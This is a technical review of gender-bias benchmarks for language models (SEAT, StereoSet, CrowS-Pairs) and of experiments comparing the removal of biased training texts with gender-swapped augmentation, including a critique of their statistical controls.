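The bias score that Dolci and colleagues used ignores gender words, so a swapped copy scores the same as its original, and adding copies of high-scoring pairs raises the average. Suppose the average is 0.04 for the whole corpus and 0.08 for the top 10%. Removing the top 10% lowers the average to about 0.036, while adding swapped copies of the 60% of those pairs that contain gender words raises it to about 0.042. By this measure, augmentation makes the corpus more biased, even though each copied context now appears with both genders.

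In the nurse example, counting how often "nurse" appears with each gender shows the improvement from augmentation but no change after exclusion. The count also does not measure explicit stereotypes, which exclusion removes and augmentation keeps. A developer comparing the two corpora needs both the gender balance for each occupation and the number of explicit stereotypes that remain.

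## Measuring the bias that remains after training

Researchers test a trained model for residual bias in two ways. Intrinsic tests examine its vectors or the probabilities it gives to words. Downstream tests measure how it treats men and women in a task, such as identifying people's occupations. Experiments on exclusion and augmentation rely mostly on the intrinsic tests SEAT, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs.

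### The Sentence Encoder Association Test

May, Wang and colleagues (2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*. SEAT extends the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), the type of test that the Brunet and Hall Maudslay teams used on word vectors. It puts each word into sentences with little meaning of their own, such as "This is Katie", and compares the sentence vectors.

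One subtest measures whether male names are closer to careers and female names closer to family. It first calculates an association for each sentence *w* that contains a name:

*s*(*w*) = mean cos(*w*, career sentences) − mean cos(*w*, family sentences)

The effect size, *d*, then compares the two genders:

*d* = (mean *s* for male names − mean *s* for female names) / standard deviation of *s* for all names

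A value of 0 means no difference, and a negative value means that female names are closer to careers. A value of 1.2 means that the male average is 1.2 standard deviations above the female average. This happens, for example, when the averages are 0.04 and −0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.05. If the associations follow a bell curve with the same spread for each gender, a random male name is closer to careers than a random female name about 86% of the time. With groups of equal size, *d* cannot exceed 2, so 1.2 is a strong association.

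The effect size measures how clearly the genders separate, but not how large the gap is. If a treatment halved every association, the gap and the standard deviation would both halve, so *d* would still be 1.2.

SEAT has six gender subtests, which cover careers, maths and science, each with given names and with words such as "woman". *Prompt Tuning Pushes Farther, Contrastive Learning Pulls Closer* (2023) averages their absolute effect sizes, so that opposite biases don't cancel out. Chance alone keeps this average above zero. The career subtest has only eight names for each gender, and dividing those names into two groups at random would still give an average absolute effect size of about 0.4 at word level. Using more sentence templates doesn't reduce this chance effect, because it doesn't add names.

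May and colleagues found that InferSent, the encoder that Dolci and colleagues retrained, scored 1.69 on the career subtest, while BERT scored only 0.08. But BERT showed a highly significant link between gender and maths (*p* = 0.00001) and no significant link between gender and science (*p* = 0.14), although the two stereotypes are nearly the same. May and colleagues warn that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that a model has none.

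### StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs instead present a language model with forced choices. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) contains about 17,000 items, about 2,000 of them on gender. In one item, the sentence "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" can be completed with "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) or "fish" (unrelated).

Parihar and colleagues reported two percentages based on these choices for BERT and GPT-2, the stereotype score (ideally 50) and the language-modeling score (ideally 100).

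*CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) instead uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In one of its 1,508 pairs, an important discovery is unexpected from a "female astrophysicist" in one sentence and from a "male astrophysicist" in the other. The test compares the probabilities of the shared words, given the word for the group, so a sentence doesn't score higher just because "male" is a more common word than "female". StereoSet compares the probabilities of the options themselves, which gives common words an advantage.

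A score of 50 is neutral because a model with no preference would choose the stereotype about as often as the alternative. A score of 40 is as far from neutral as 60, but in the opposite direction. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025), Zakizadeh and Pilehvar report that one treatment lowered BERT-large's CrowS-Pairs score from 55.34 to 46.56. The score fell by almost nine points, but because it crossed to the other side of neutral, its distance from 50 shrank by only about two, from 5.3 to 3.4.

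Even a score of exactly 50 doesn't prove that a model is fair. A model that chooses at random scores 50, and so does one that consistently chooses the stereotype on half the items and rejects it on the rest. The language-modeling score identifies the random model, which would also score 50 there, but not the second model.

Nadeem and colleagues combine the two scores into one, called icat:

icat = language-modeling score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

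An ideal model has an icat score of 100, and a model that always or never chooses the stereotype scores 0. The icat scores calculated from Parihar and colleagues' figures for BERT are 64 before treatment and 57 after plain gender swapping. The stereotype score moved closer to 50, but the model lost enough language ability to lower its icat score. Icat can also rise without any change in bias. If the stereotype score stays at 60, raising the language-modeling score from 80 to 90 raises icat from 64 to 72.

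### Poorly built items and small samples

Many of the items in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs don't measure what they should. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) checked random samples from both datasets in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*. Of the sampled items, 6% of StereoSet's fill-in-the-blank items and 3% of CrowS-Pairs items had no flaws. In StereoSet's other format, where the model chooses a follow-up sentence, every sampled item had at least one flaw. Even if basic flaws such as spelling and grammar errors are ignored, no more than 10% of the sampled items are acceptable in CrowS-Pairs or either StereoSet format.

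One CrowS-Pairs item compares women with house burglars. A StereoSet item offers "caring" and "mean" as descriptions of a mother. No father appears in the item, so it can't detect the harmful belief that mothers are more caring than fathers.

Nangia and colleagues reported that annotators accepted 80% of a CrowS-Pairs sample, compared with 62% for StereoSet. But their check mainly tested whether people agreed on which sentence was more stereotypical, so an item could pass even if its comparison made no sense.

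Blodgett and colleagues also question whether 50 is a neutral score, because nobody balanced the items to ensure that an unbiased model would score 50. If one sentence in a pair is more plausible, a good model should choose it.

The number of items also limits precision. CrowS-Pairs has 262 gender pairs, so each pair changes the score by about 0.4 points, and the margin of error for a score near 50 is about six points either way. BERT's original gender score of 58.0 is just outside that margin. In one of Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's experiments, a fall from 58.02 to 57.25 is a difference of two pairs. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that the pairs are short, isolated sentences about mainly American biases, so they reveal little about longer texts or other countries.

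### Tests that disagree about the same model

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar applied three benchmarks to models treated with counterfactual augmentation, which they unusually describe as replacing gendered terms with neutral ones. The third benchmark, DiFair, gives a gender neutrality score, with 100 as the ideal. The table shows the scores before and after treatment.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | StereoSet icat (ideal 100) | DiFair (ideal 100) |
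|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 58.02 → 51.15 | 62.02 → 72.98 | 63.91 → 86.44 |
| RoBERTa-base | 54.96 → 51.15 | 66.50 → 63.59 | 73.38 → 82.58 |
| BERT-large, treated from the start of training | 55.34 → 53.82 | 63.99 → 70.59 | 58.70 → 84.26 |
| BERT-large, treated after training | 55.34 → 56.87 | 63.99 → 69.14 | 58.70 → 84.56 |

RoBERTa-base improved on two benchmarks and got worse on StereoSet. BERT-large, when treated after training, got worse on CrowS-Pairs and improved on the others. The CrowS-Pairs change was only four pairs, so it may be noise, but a researcher using only one benchmark could still have reached the opposite conclusion about the treatment.

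*How Far Can It Go* (Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues, 2023) reports a sharper contradiction between SEAT and a score based on how much a phrase such as "is a doctor" changes the probabilities of "he" and "she". Context-debias retrains BERT-large so that the vectors of stereotyped words are at right angles to those of gender words. It sharply reduced bias according to SEAT but increased it according to the probability score. Sent-debias, which removes a gender direction from the finished vectors, had the opposite effect on both measures. Each treatment changes a different part of the model, so it can do well on a test of that part and badly on another.

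### Bias that disappears from a test but not from the model

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that a treatment can remove the bias a test measures but leave most of the underlying pattern in place. They examined two treatments for word embeddings. One removes the gender direction from finished vectors, and the other trains GloVe to concentrate gender in a single number that users can drop. After such treatment, "nurse" is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

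Removing the gender direction from two vectors of length 1 lowers their dot product by the product of their cosines with that direction. "Pink" and "dress" have cosines of 0.257 and 0.286, so their dot product falls by only 0.07. If their similarity was 0.50 before treatment, it would be about 0.46 afterwards, once the vectors are rescaled to length 1.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words that leaned most strongly male or female before treatment and used a program to sort them into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the words' original leanings with 92.5% accuracy after one treatment and 85.6% after the other. A classifier trained on 1,000 treated words then predicted the original leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9% and 96.5% accuracy, respectively, compared with 50% for guessing.

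Removing biased texts and adding gender-swapped copies both change which words occur together, so either could in principle also weaken the link between "nurse" and "receptionist". Similar checks by Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest that gender swapping weakens such links, but only partly.

Tokpo and colleagues looked for hidden bias in newer models. They trained a classifier to separate the vectors of male and female words, then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer" in sentences without gender words. In ALBERT-large, Sent-debias greatly reduced the classifier's confidence but hardly changed its accuracy. Low confidence offers little protection, because a program that sorts job applicants could still use a weak signal that is usually correct.

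Zakizadeh and Pilehvar measured how easily a simple classifier could recover people's gender from a model's vectors for their biographies. Their measure, compression, is how many times shorter a record of the genders becomes when the vectors help to predict it. In the last layer of BERT-large, compression fell from 23.08 to 11.98 when augmentation was used from the start of training, but only to 20.34 when it was applied afterwards. This is evidence for editing the corpus early. However, biographies usually contain "he" or "she", and a good model's vectors should reflect those words, so the remaining compression is not all bias.

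### Test scores and behavior in real tasks

Developers care about intrinsic scores mainly because they expect them to predict how a model will behave in use. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this expectation on hundreds of models. They made word embeddings more or less biased, then used them for coreference resolution and hate-speech detection. In one method, a form of exclusion, they removed stereotypical sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" to lower bias and counter-stereotypical ones to raise it.

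WEAT scores did not reliably predict bias in the tasks. In coreference resolution, lower WEAT scores went with less bias for word2vec embeddings but not for fastText, which builds word vectors from smaller pieces of words. In English hate-speech detection, when the researchers had edited the corpus, lower WEAT scores tended to go with a larger gap in recall between hate speech against men and hate speech against women.

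Mismatched word lists explain part of this. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with WEAT word lists drawn from the task data. The correlation became moderate to high for coreference resolution but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. Even at a WEAT score of 0, the coreference system's F1 differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

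In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), an intrinsic measure correlated strongly with task bias when calculated on one dataset but explained only 2.5% of the variation when calculated on another. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compares five models on biographies and reports that CrowS-Pairs predicted task bias less well than one variant of WEAT did.

Tokpo and colleagues took models that had already received augmentation, Context-debias or Sent-debias and fine-tuned them (trained them further for a task) to identify occupations or toxic comments. None of the three treatments by itself significantly reduced the gap between men and women in the true-positive rate. Swapping or deleting gender words in the task's own training data did reduce the gap, and augmentation at both stages worked best.

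Zakizadeh and Pilehvar suggest that the remaining bias may be mostly in the classifier that developers add on top of the model, which learns from the task data. They found that fine-tuning on occupations removed much of the gender information from the models' vectors, often leaving less than in an untrained network. Editing the pretraining corpus can't correct bias in the task data, such as a biased collection of CVs.

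A recent study of chatbots found a similar result, although for social class instead of gender. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) had eight models estimate social status from Chilean surnames, then score otherwise identical candidates for jobs, university places, fellowships and legal aid. The probability of high status that Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned was 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones, yet its decisions hardly differed. For five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation.

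The correlation between association and decisions across the eight models was only 0.20, but with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The individual models are better evidence, because they show that a strong association can exist without affecting a decision.

### Controls for a fair comparison

Even with a good test, a change in score may have a cause other than the removal or swapping of texts. A fair comparison needs at least five controls:

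1. Train a baseline model on the unedited corpus with the same software and settings. Comparing the new model with a published one mixes the effect of the edit with every other difference in data and training. If researchers only continue training an existing model, the baseline needs the same amount of further training on unedited text.

2. Remove or duplicate the same amount of text at random. Without this matched control, exclusion can seem to work because it has damaged the model. If the damage makes a model guess on a fifth of the items, a stereotype score of 60 falls to 58, although the model has learned nothing new about gender. Nangia and colleagues found that BERT, the weakest of their three models on most tasks, also had the lowest overall bias score. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues never removed more than 5% of a corpus, which limits the effect of size but doesn't measure it.

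3. Give every model the same number of training steps. Otherwise, a model trained on a smaller corpus may look fairer only because it has had less time to develop the bias.

4. Repeat the training with several random seeds. The seed determines a model's starting values and usually the order of its training texts. Suppose that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of two points. Two single runs will then differ by more than 5.5 points one time in twenty, even if the edit has no effect. With five runs per corpus, the averages will differ by more than 2.5 points equally rarely.

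5. Test for bias against groups that the edit did not target. Otherwise, a researcher may report a success when the bias has only moved. Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, removed sentences that stereotyped men from Wikipedia, and a small model trained on the rest became more stereotyped about women. In another experiment, further training on text without any mention of women increased stereotyping of Christians. The researchers used only one seed, so some of these shifts may be chance, but *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) also reports that reducing one bias can make others worse.

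## Experiments that compare removal with gender swapping

Three studies have each trained one kind of model both on corpora with texts removed and on corpora with genders swapped, then compared the bias that remained. None has all five controls needed for a fair comparison, and the studies differ in what they removed and swapped.

| | Dolci and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Trhlik and colleagues |
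|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | SNLI | English Wikipedia | BabyLM |
| Models | A sentence encoder | TinyBERT and GPT-2 | A small model similar to BERT |
| Texts removed | Pairs with the highest bias scores | Stereotyped sentences, or every sentence that mentions a group | Toxic sentences |
| Gender swapping | Adds copies | Replaces the originals | Adds copies |
| Matched random control | None | None | For removing and for copying |
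| Repeat runs | None | None | For swapped copies only |

### A sentence encoder trained on edited SNLI

Dolci and colleagues trained InferSent's network on eight edited versions of SNLI, four without the pairs that scored highest for bias and four with gender-swapped copies of those pairs added. They compared the resulting encoders with one trained on the original SNLI. The table gives the average SEAT effect size over the six gender subtests, where 0 means no measured bias.

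| Pairs flagged | Flagged pairs removed | Swapped copies added |
|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 1.254 | 1.254 |
| 3% | 1.138 | 1.209 |
| 5% | 1.012 | 1.197 |
| 7% | 1.180 | 1.122 |
| 10% | 1.070 | 1.028 |

Every edited corpus led to a lower score than the original. Exclusion did better at the 3% and 5% thresholds, and augmentation at 7% and 10%. Averaged over all four, exclusion lowered the score by 12% and augmentation by 9%.

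The remaining bias is strong. Even the best result in the table, 1.012, would mean on a single subtest that about 80% of the time, a random male example is closer to the stereotypically male subject than a random female example is.

Eight improvements out of eight are also weaker evidence than they seem, because all eight comparisons use the same original encoder. If editing had no effect, that encoder would still have the highest of the nine scores one time in nine. The researchers also had no matched control, so they could not separate the effect of debiasing from the effect of a smaller or larger corpus.

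### How much the threshold matters

With augmentation, the score fell every time the threshold flagged more pairs. Four scores in random order would line up this way only one time in 24, so the trend is probably real.

The largest gain, however, came from copying pairs with lower bias scores. Copying the 3% of pairs with the highest scores added about 10,300 pairs and lowered the effect size by 0.045. Raising the threshold from 7% to 10% added about as many copies but lowered the effect size by 0.094. Either the difference is due to chance or the bias score is a poor guide to which copies help most.

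Excluding more pairs did not steadily reduce bias. Removing 5% gave the best result in the experiment, but removing another 2% undid more than two-thirds of the improvement. The larger removal includes everything in the smaller one, so it is hard to see why removing the extra 11,400 pairs would bring the bias back. Some of those pairs may have contradicted stereotypes, since the bias score treats "He is a nurse" and "She is a nurse" alike, but differences between training runs are a simpler explanation.

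One SEAT test gives a rough idea of how large such differences are. It measures whether musical instruments are closer to pleasant words than weapons are, a comparison unrelated to gender. The effect size was 0.894 for the original encoder and between 0.924 and 1.160 for the edited ones. Much of this spread is probably chance, because no edit targeted instruments or weapons, although Dolci and colleagues see the increase as a strengthening of correct associations.

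The eight edited encoders' scores on this test have a standard deviation of about 0.09. If scores on each gender subtest varied by the same amount, independently of the others, the difference between two averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.05. Only the 0.185 gap between the methods at 5% would then be clearly larger than chance. Even that gap is uncertain, because scores on the maths and science subtests tend to rise and fall together, which makes the averages noisier.

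These results therefore don't support choosing 5% as the best threshold for exclusion, or preferring one method below a certain threshold and the other above it. Settling either question would require several runs at each threshold.

### Names and gender words

Results differ greatly between subtests, which the averages don't show. Three of the six subtests use given names, and three use words such as "woman" and "brother". (Dolci and colleagues say the second version of every subtest uses gender words, but in standard SEAT this is true only for careers. The second versions for maths and science use names.) The table separates the two groups.

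| Pairs flagged | Names, after removal | Names, after copying | Gender words, after removal | Gender words, after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 3% | 1.58 | 1.65 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 5% | 1.49 | 1.60 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| 7% | 1.55 | 1.58 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 1.50 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 0.45 |

Copying halved the bias for gender words at the 10% threshold but left the bias for names almost unchanged. Nearly all the improvement in the average came from the two subtests that link gender words to maths and to science. Exclusion did slightly better than copying on names at every threshold.

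The result for names is surprising, because the program swapped 2,500 pairs of them. A likely reason is that SNLI contains few names to swap, since its sentences are based on photo captions, which usually describe people as "a man" or "two girls". An encoder treated this way could still associate "John" with science after it had largely stopped associating "man" with it, which would be a serious weakness in a program that reads CVs.

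### Accuracy and the word vectors

Neither method made the encoder noticeably less accurate. Dolci and colleagues tested it on twelve outside tasks, including judging whether a review is positive and whether two sentences mean the same. The original encoder averaged 79.45, and the edited ones ranged from 79.35 to 79.89. The highest average came from removing 3% of the pairs, but this probably didn't make the encoder better in general. The tasks don't test the subjects that exclusion removed most, such as football and fashion.

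The encoder learned only some of its associations from SNLI. It builds sentence vectors from GloVe word vectors, which were trained on 840 billion tokens of web text that the researchers did not edit. Changing SNLI altered how the network combined the word vectors but not the word vectors themselves.

To test how much the word vectors contributed to the bias, the researchers removed the gender direction from the vectors of neutral words and trained the encoder on the unedited SNLI. The average effect size fell to 0.679, a reduction more than twice as large as the best one from editing the corpus. This suggests that much of the measured bias comes from the word vectors, which editing SNLI cannot change.

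The true difference may be smaller, because SEAT is an association test, and Gonen and Goldberg showed that removing a gender direction hides bias from such tests without removing most of the underlying pattern. The treatment almost eliminated the link between gender words and science (from 1.269 to 0.008) but barely changed the link between names and maths (1.543 and 1.552).

Debiasing the vectors lowered average accuracy by 1.73 points and accuracy at classifying questions by 6.8 points, so Dolci and colleagues advise against combining it with their own methods. But the loss of accuracy depends on the vectors. With word2vec, debiasing lowered bias from 1.351 to 0.933, and average accuracy was only 0.52 points below that of ordinary word2vec.

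The experiment is therefore a limited test of corpus editing. Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained even the word vectors on edited news text, and some of their treatments removed most of the measured bias.

### GPT-2 trained on edited Wikipedia

Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by training whole models on edited text. They used TinyBERT, which has 14 million parameters, and GPT-2, which has 124 million, and edited a copy of the English Wikipedia from June 2023 in three ways:

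- They removed sentences that a detector flagged as stereotyping one group, such as women.
- They removed every sentence that mentioned the group, whether or not it contained a stereotype.
- They swapped all references to the groups in a category, such as male and female words.

The swap replaces the original text, so it is substitution with a probability of 1. As the formula for substitution shows, this reverses an imbalance instead of removing it. The study therefore doesn't test ordinary augmentation, which keeps both versions.

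The table shows StereoSet results for GPT-2 trained from scratch. The columns for women and men give the stereotype scores for items about each group, and the ideal score is 50. A higher language score is better.

| Edit to Wikipedia | Women | Men | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 83.3 |
| Stereotypes about women removed | 55.8 | 57.8 | 82.3 |
| Stereotypes about men removed | 55.5 | 54.4 | 82.7 |
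| Mentions of women removed | 49.7 | 57.0 | 80.8 |
| Mentions of men removed | 54.6 | 52.5 | 80.3 |
| Genders swapped | 52.9 | 55.4 | 81.5 |

Removing stereotypes about women hardly changed the score for women. Swapping moved both scores closer to 50, by 3.4 points for women and 1.6 for men.

The study has no random control, but Zheng and colleagues also trained ten versions of GPT-2 on text edited for race or religion, and these can serve as a rough substitute. These models scored from 54.6 to 56.3 for women and from 55.8 to 58.6 for men, although nobody had edited their text for gender. Both scores after removing stereotypes about women fall within these ranges, so there is no clear sign that the removal had any effect. After swapping, both scores fall outside the ranges, though the one for men only narrowly.

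Removing stereotypes about men did work for men, lowering their score to 54.4. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the detector may have missed more of the stereotypes about women. It had an F1 of 0.98 on CrowS-Pairs, but that dataset consists of purpose-written sentences, and every detector that Görge and colleagues tested did worse on ordinary text.

The model with every mention of women removed from its corpus scored closest to 50, but it is probably the least useful one. It was trained on hardly any sentences containing the word "woman", so it has little basis for preferring one description of women over another. Its language score fell by 2.5 points, and a corpus without women has the worst possible representation bias.

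Swapping also lowered the language score, by 1.9 points, compared with 1.1 for removing stereotypes about women. The ten models edited for race or religion scored between 82.9 and 83.6, so the drop from swapping is probably real. Icat, which combines the language score with stereotyping across all groups, was 73.9 both before and after swapping.

The researchers also took GPT-2 models already trained on ordinary text and trained them further on edited Wikipedia. The table lists the score for women first, then the score for men.

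| Training | Baseline | Stereotypes about women removed | Genders swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, all of Wikipedia | 56.3 / 57.0 | 55.8 / 57.8 | 52.9 / 55.4 |
| Further training, all of Wikipedia | 61.1 / 63.2 | 60.9 / 63.2 | 58.3 / 62.7 |
| Further training, 5% of Wikipedia | 62.1 / 62.4 | 61.6 / 62.8 | 60.0 / 60.1 |

Swapping lowered both scores in all three settings, while removing stereotypes about women never lowered the score for women by more than about half a point. This consistency is more convincing than any single row. But the comparison gives swapping an advantage, because swapping treats both genders at once and no version of the corpus had stereotypes about both women and men removed.

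### The opposite result on CrowS-Pairs

Swapping looks harmful on CrowS-Pairs, where a score of 50 is neutral. The gender score of GPT-2 trained from scratch fell from 51.2 to 40.5, and TinyBERT's fell from 51.2 to 44.3. After swapping, both models assign a higher likelihood to the anti-stereotypical sentence in most pairs, and GPT-2's score is much further from neutral than before.

This is the expected result of reversing every imbalance. Swapping each document with probability one half should give a score nearer to 50, but Zheng and colleagues did not try this.

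The two benchmarks probably disagree because they compare options differently. CrowS-Pairs varies the gender word, so its score depends directly on which gender appears in which context. StereoSet varies the description, and swapping genders doesn't change how common each description is in the corpus, so part of the model's preference would remain.

After GPT-2 had been trained on ordinary text, further training on gender-swapped text brought its CrowS-Pairs score closer to neutral, from 59.2 to 55.7. Because the model was trained on both ordinary and swapped text, this method is closer to augmentation than to full substitution. Removing stereotypes about men lowered the score further, to 53.4, while removing stereotypes about women left it at 58.8. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the benchmark and on which gender's stereotypes the developer removes.

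Some of the baselines are also doubtful. A caption in the paper describes the TinyBERT baseline as the released model, which would mean that the researchers did not retrain it. But the baseline's StereoSet results differ between the experiments with all of Wikipedia and those with 5% of it, so there must be more than one baseline model. On CrowS-Pairs, the baseline has identical scores in all four TinyBERT experiments, so it can't be a matched baseline for each of them.

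The race and religion scores point to the same problem. All 15 TinyBERT models trained from scratch on edited versions of the full Wikipedia have a higher religion score and a lower race score than the baseline, whichever group the edit targeted. Fifteen different edits are unlikely to have the same side effects, so a difference in how the baseline was trained would better explain the pattern.

TinyBERT's reversal after gender swapping does not depend on that baseline. The other 14 edited models have gender scores between 48.9 and 55.3, so the swapped model's 44.3 is unusual among models with the same training. The GPT-2 baselines look sounder because their scores differ between training from scratch and further training, as they should if the researchers trained a separate baseline for each.

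### Side effects on other groups

An edit aimed at gender can also change how a model treats other groups. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* points out that evaluations often miss this because they measure only the bias a method targets. The table shows StereoSet scores for race and religion in the same GPT-2 models trained from scratch.

| Edit to Wikipedia | Black | White | Christian | Muslim |
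|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 55.6 | 54.1 | 60.3 | 56.0 |
| Stereotypes about women removed | 55.1 | 54.3 | 53.1 | 57.6 |
| Stereotypes about men removed | 52.8 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 56.3 |
| Mentions of women removed | 54.5 | 54.6 | 54.3 | 57.3 |
| Mentions of men removed | 54.6 | 53.0 | 53.1 | 55.2 |
| Genders swapped | 55.4 | 53.9 | 59.1 | 55.6 |

Zheng and colleagues emphasize the harmful changes, such as the higher scores for Muslims after text about women was removed. But of the 16 scores after a removal, 11 were closer to 50 than the baseline and five were further away. The largest increase was 1.7 points, while the score for Christians fell by as much as 7.2. Swapping brought all four scores slightly closer to 50.

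Swapping worked less well for TinyBERT. The model's scores worsened for white people (from 53.4 to 55.8) and Black people (from 53.2 to 54.5), but improved for Christians (from 60.2 to 57.8). Swapping "he" and "she" leaves every mention of race in place, so it is hard to explain why stereotypes about race would grow.

To find out why some stereotype scores had changed, Zheng and colleagues estimated how much each word in a sentence influenced the model's internal representation of that sentence, and compared the edited models with their baselines. The differences were very small, even where the scores had changed. They conclude that the mechanism is unknown. Because they used only one random seed, the changes in the scores may be due to chance.

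Some of the reported side effects are tiny. In one of the main examples, removing stereotypes about men made TinyBERT more stereotyped about women, but the score rose only from 51.5 to 51.9. Another reported effect doesn't match the paper's own figures. The text describes a large increase in stereotypes about men after removing stereotypes about Christians, but the table shows a fall from 51.8 to 49.7, which is closer to neutral.

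Individual sentences can still reveal important changes. After training without stereotypes about men, TinyBERT assigned a much higher probability to "racist" than to "inclusive" as the ending of "Todd was white and …". A developer who tested only for gender bias would not notice this.

The largest model in the study is LLaMA-2, with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it further on Wikipedia text that excluded every sentence mentioning women. Its score for women fell from 70.7 to 66.3. The side effects for other groups were again mixed. Scores rose by 1.3 points each for Black people and Christians, but fell by 2.6 for white people and 4.0 for Muslims.

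The comparison seems to be with LLaMA-2 as released, not with a version trained further on unedited Wikipedia. Some of the changes may therefore come from the extra training on Wikipedia rather than from removing biased texts. The researchers did not try gender swapping on LLaMA-2, so this test does not show which method works better.

### Small models with random controls

Trhlik and colleagues ran the best-controlled of the three studies. They trained a small BERT-like model from scratch on different versions of the BabyLM corpus and compared all versions over the same number of training steps. They measured bias by averaging the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores, and language ability by averaging two tests of grammar and dialogue and one of basic world knowledge. They plot the results over the course of training.

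| Version of the corpus | Effect on bias | Effect on language ability |
|---|---|---|
| Gender-swapped copies added | Clear fall | Slower learning at first, close to the baseline by the end |
| Random sentences duplicated (control) | Small fall | Same loss as with swapped copies |
| Toxic sentences removed | Large fall | Slight loss |
| Other sentences removed at random (control) | Smaller fall than after removing toxic ones | Same loss as after removing toxic ones |
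| Toxic sentences rewritten by a language model | Small fall | Slight gain |
| Demographic references changed by a language model | Larger fall than with swapped copies | Gain |

The controls matter because weaker models tend to look less biased. The correlation between language ability and bias was 0.83 across nine models trained on small corpora like BabyLM, and 0.75 across 16 standard models. Duplicating text at random slowed learning as much as adding gender-swapped copies did, but lowered bias only a little, so most of the reduction in bias from the swapped copies must come from swapping the genders. By the same reasoning, the effect of removing toxic text is not due only to the smaller corpus.

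The researchers repeated the training on swapped copies with four random seeds, and the curves barely differed. This is the strongest evidence in any of the three studies that augmentation lowers a model's measured bias. They don't report repeat runs for removing toxic sentences.

That removal targeted toxic and hateful sentences, which make up 3.39% of the corpus, rather than gender stereotypes. The examples the researchers give include racist and sexual insults. "She is a nurse" and most politely worded stereotypes would stay in the corpus. The benefit may also be larger here than elsewhere, because the share of toxic sentences in BabyLM is about three times that in the text used to train BERT.

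Another mismatch is that the bias score covers race, religion and other characteristics as well as gender. Only 262 of the 1,508 pairs in CrowS-Pairs are about gender. If swapping lowered the gender score by ten points and changed nothing else, the overall score would fall by only 1.7 points. Removing racist insults can improve results on many more of the pairs. Toxicity removal could therefore lower the overall score more than swapping does without being better at reducing gender bias.

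The researchers also had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite the toxic sentences to be inoffensive while keeping their meaning, and discarded the 0.42% that it could not fix. Bias fell only slightly, which suggests that offensive wording was not its main cause. If it were, rewriting should have worked about as well as removal. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the new sentences introduced Llama's own biases. The stereotypes may also have remained in politer words, because Llama was told to preserve the meaning.

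The best results came from changing demographic references throughout the corpus. The researchers split the text into short passages. When their program found demographic terms in a passage, it randomly chose one of them and a new gender or race, and a language model rewrote the passage to match. In one example, a girl called Catherine became a boy called Cameron, and the pronouns changed too. The model changed gender in 79% of the passages and race in 5.9%, and left the rest unchanged. The new gender was non-binary in 27.9% of all passages, female in 26.8% and male in 24.2%.

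This method is closer to substitution than to augmentation, because the new passage replaces the old one. It differs from plain swapping in several ways, so the experiment can't show which difference helped. Changing race as well as gender should improve a score that includes race. The language model may also have corrected clumsy sentences, which would explain the gain in language ability. A fair control would have the same model rewrite the passages without changing anyone's gender or race.

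Using a small model instead of BERT cuts the processor time per experiment from more than 500 hours to about 30. To check that the small model was a good substitute, the researchers applied several existing debiasing methods to both models. The changes in bias and language ability matched closely, with a correlation of 0.98, but a high correlation is easier to reach with so few methods. None of those methods removed texts from a training corpus, so the check supports the results for gender swapping better than those for exclusion.

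## Selective copying and combined methods

Augmenting a whole corpus copies every text, including those that don't mention anyone's gender. The copy of a sentence about the weather, for example, is identical to the original, so it makes the corpus longer without changing its gender balance. Selective methods copy only the texts that seem relevant to gender bias. Combined methods remove some texts and swap the genders in others.

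### Ranking copies by their effect on a classifier

In *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet*, Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2023) choose copies for training classifiers, models that sort texts into categories such as toxic and not toxic. A fair classifier should give the same answer when only the gender words change. The gender equity score (GE) measures how far a classifier is from doing so:

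GE(*s*) = ‖*f*(*s*) − *f*(*s*′)‖₂

Here *s* is the original text, *s*′ is its gender-swapped copy, and *f* gives the classifier's raw scores for the categories. The double bars stand for straight-line distance. Suppose the raw scores for "not toxic" and "toxic" are −1.0 and 1.0 for the original, and −0.7 and 0.8 for the copy. GE is √(0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.36. A text without gender words always scores 0.

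The researchers calculate GE after one pass through the training data, then keep the copies with the highest GE and a random share of the originals. They test this method with BERT and RoBERTa on 16,907 tweets labeled for sexism and two sets of about 160,000 and 125,000 online comments labeled for toxicity.

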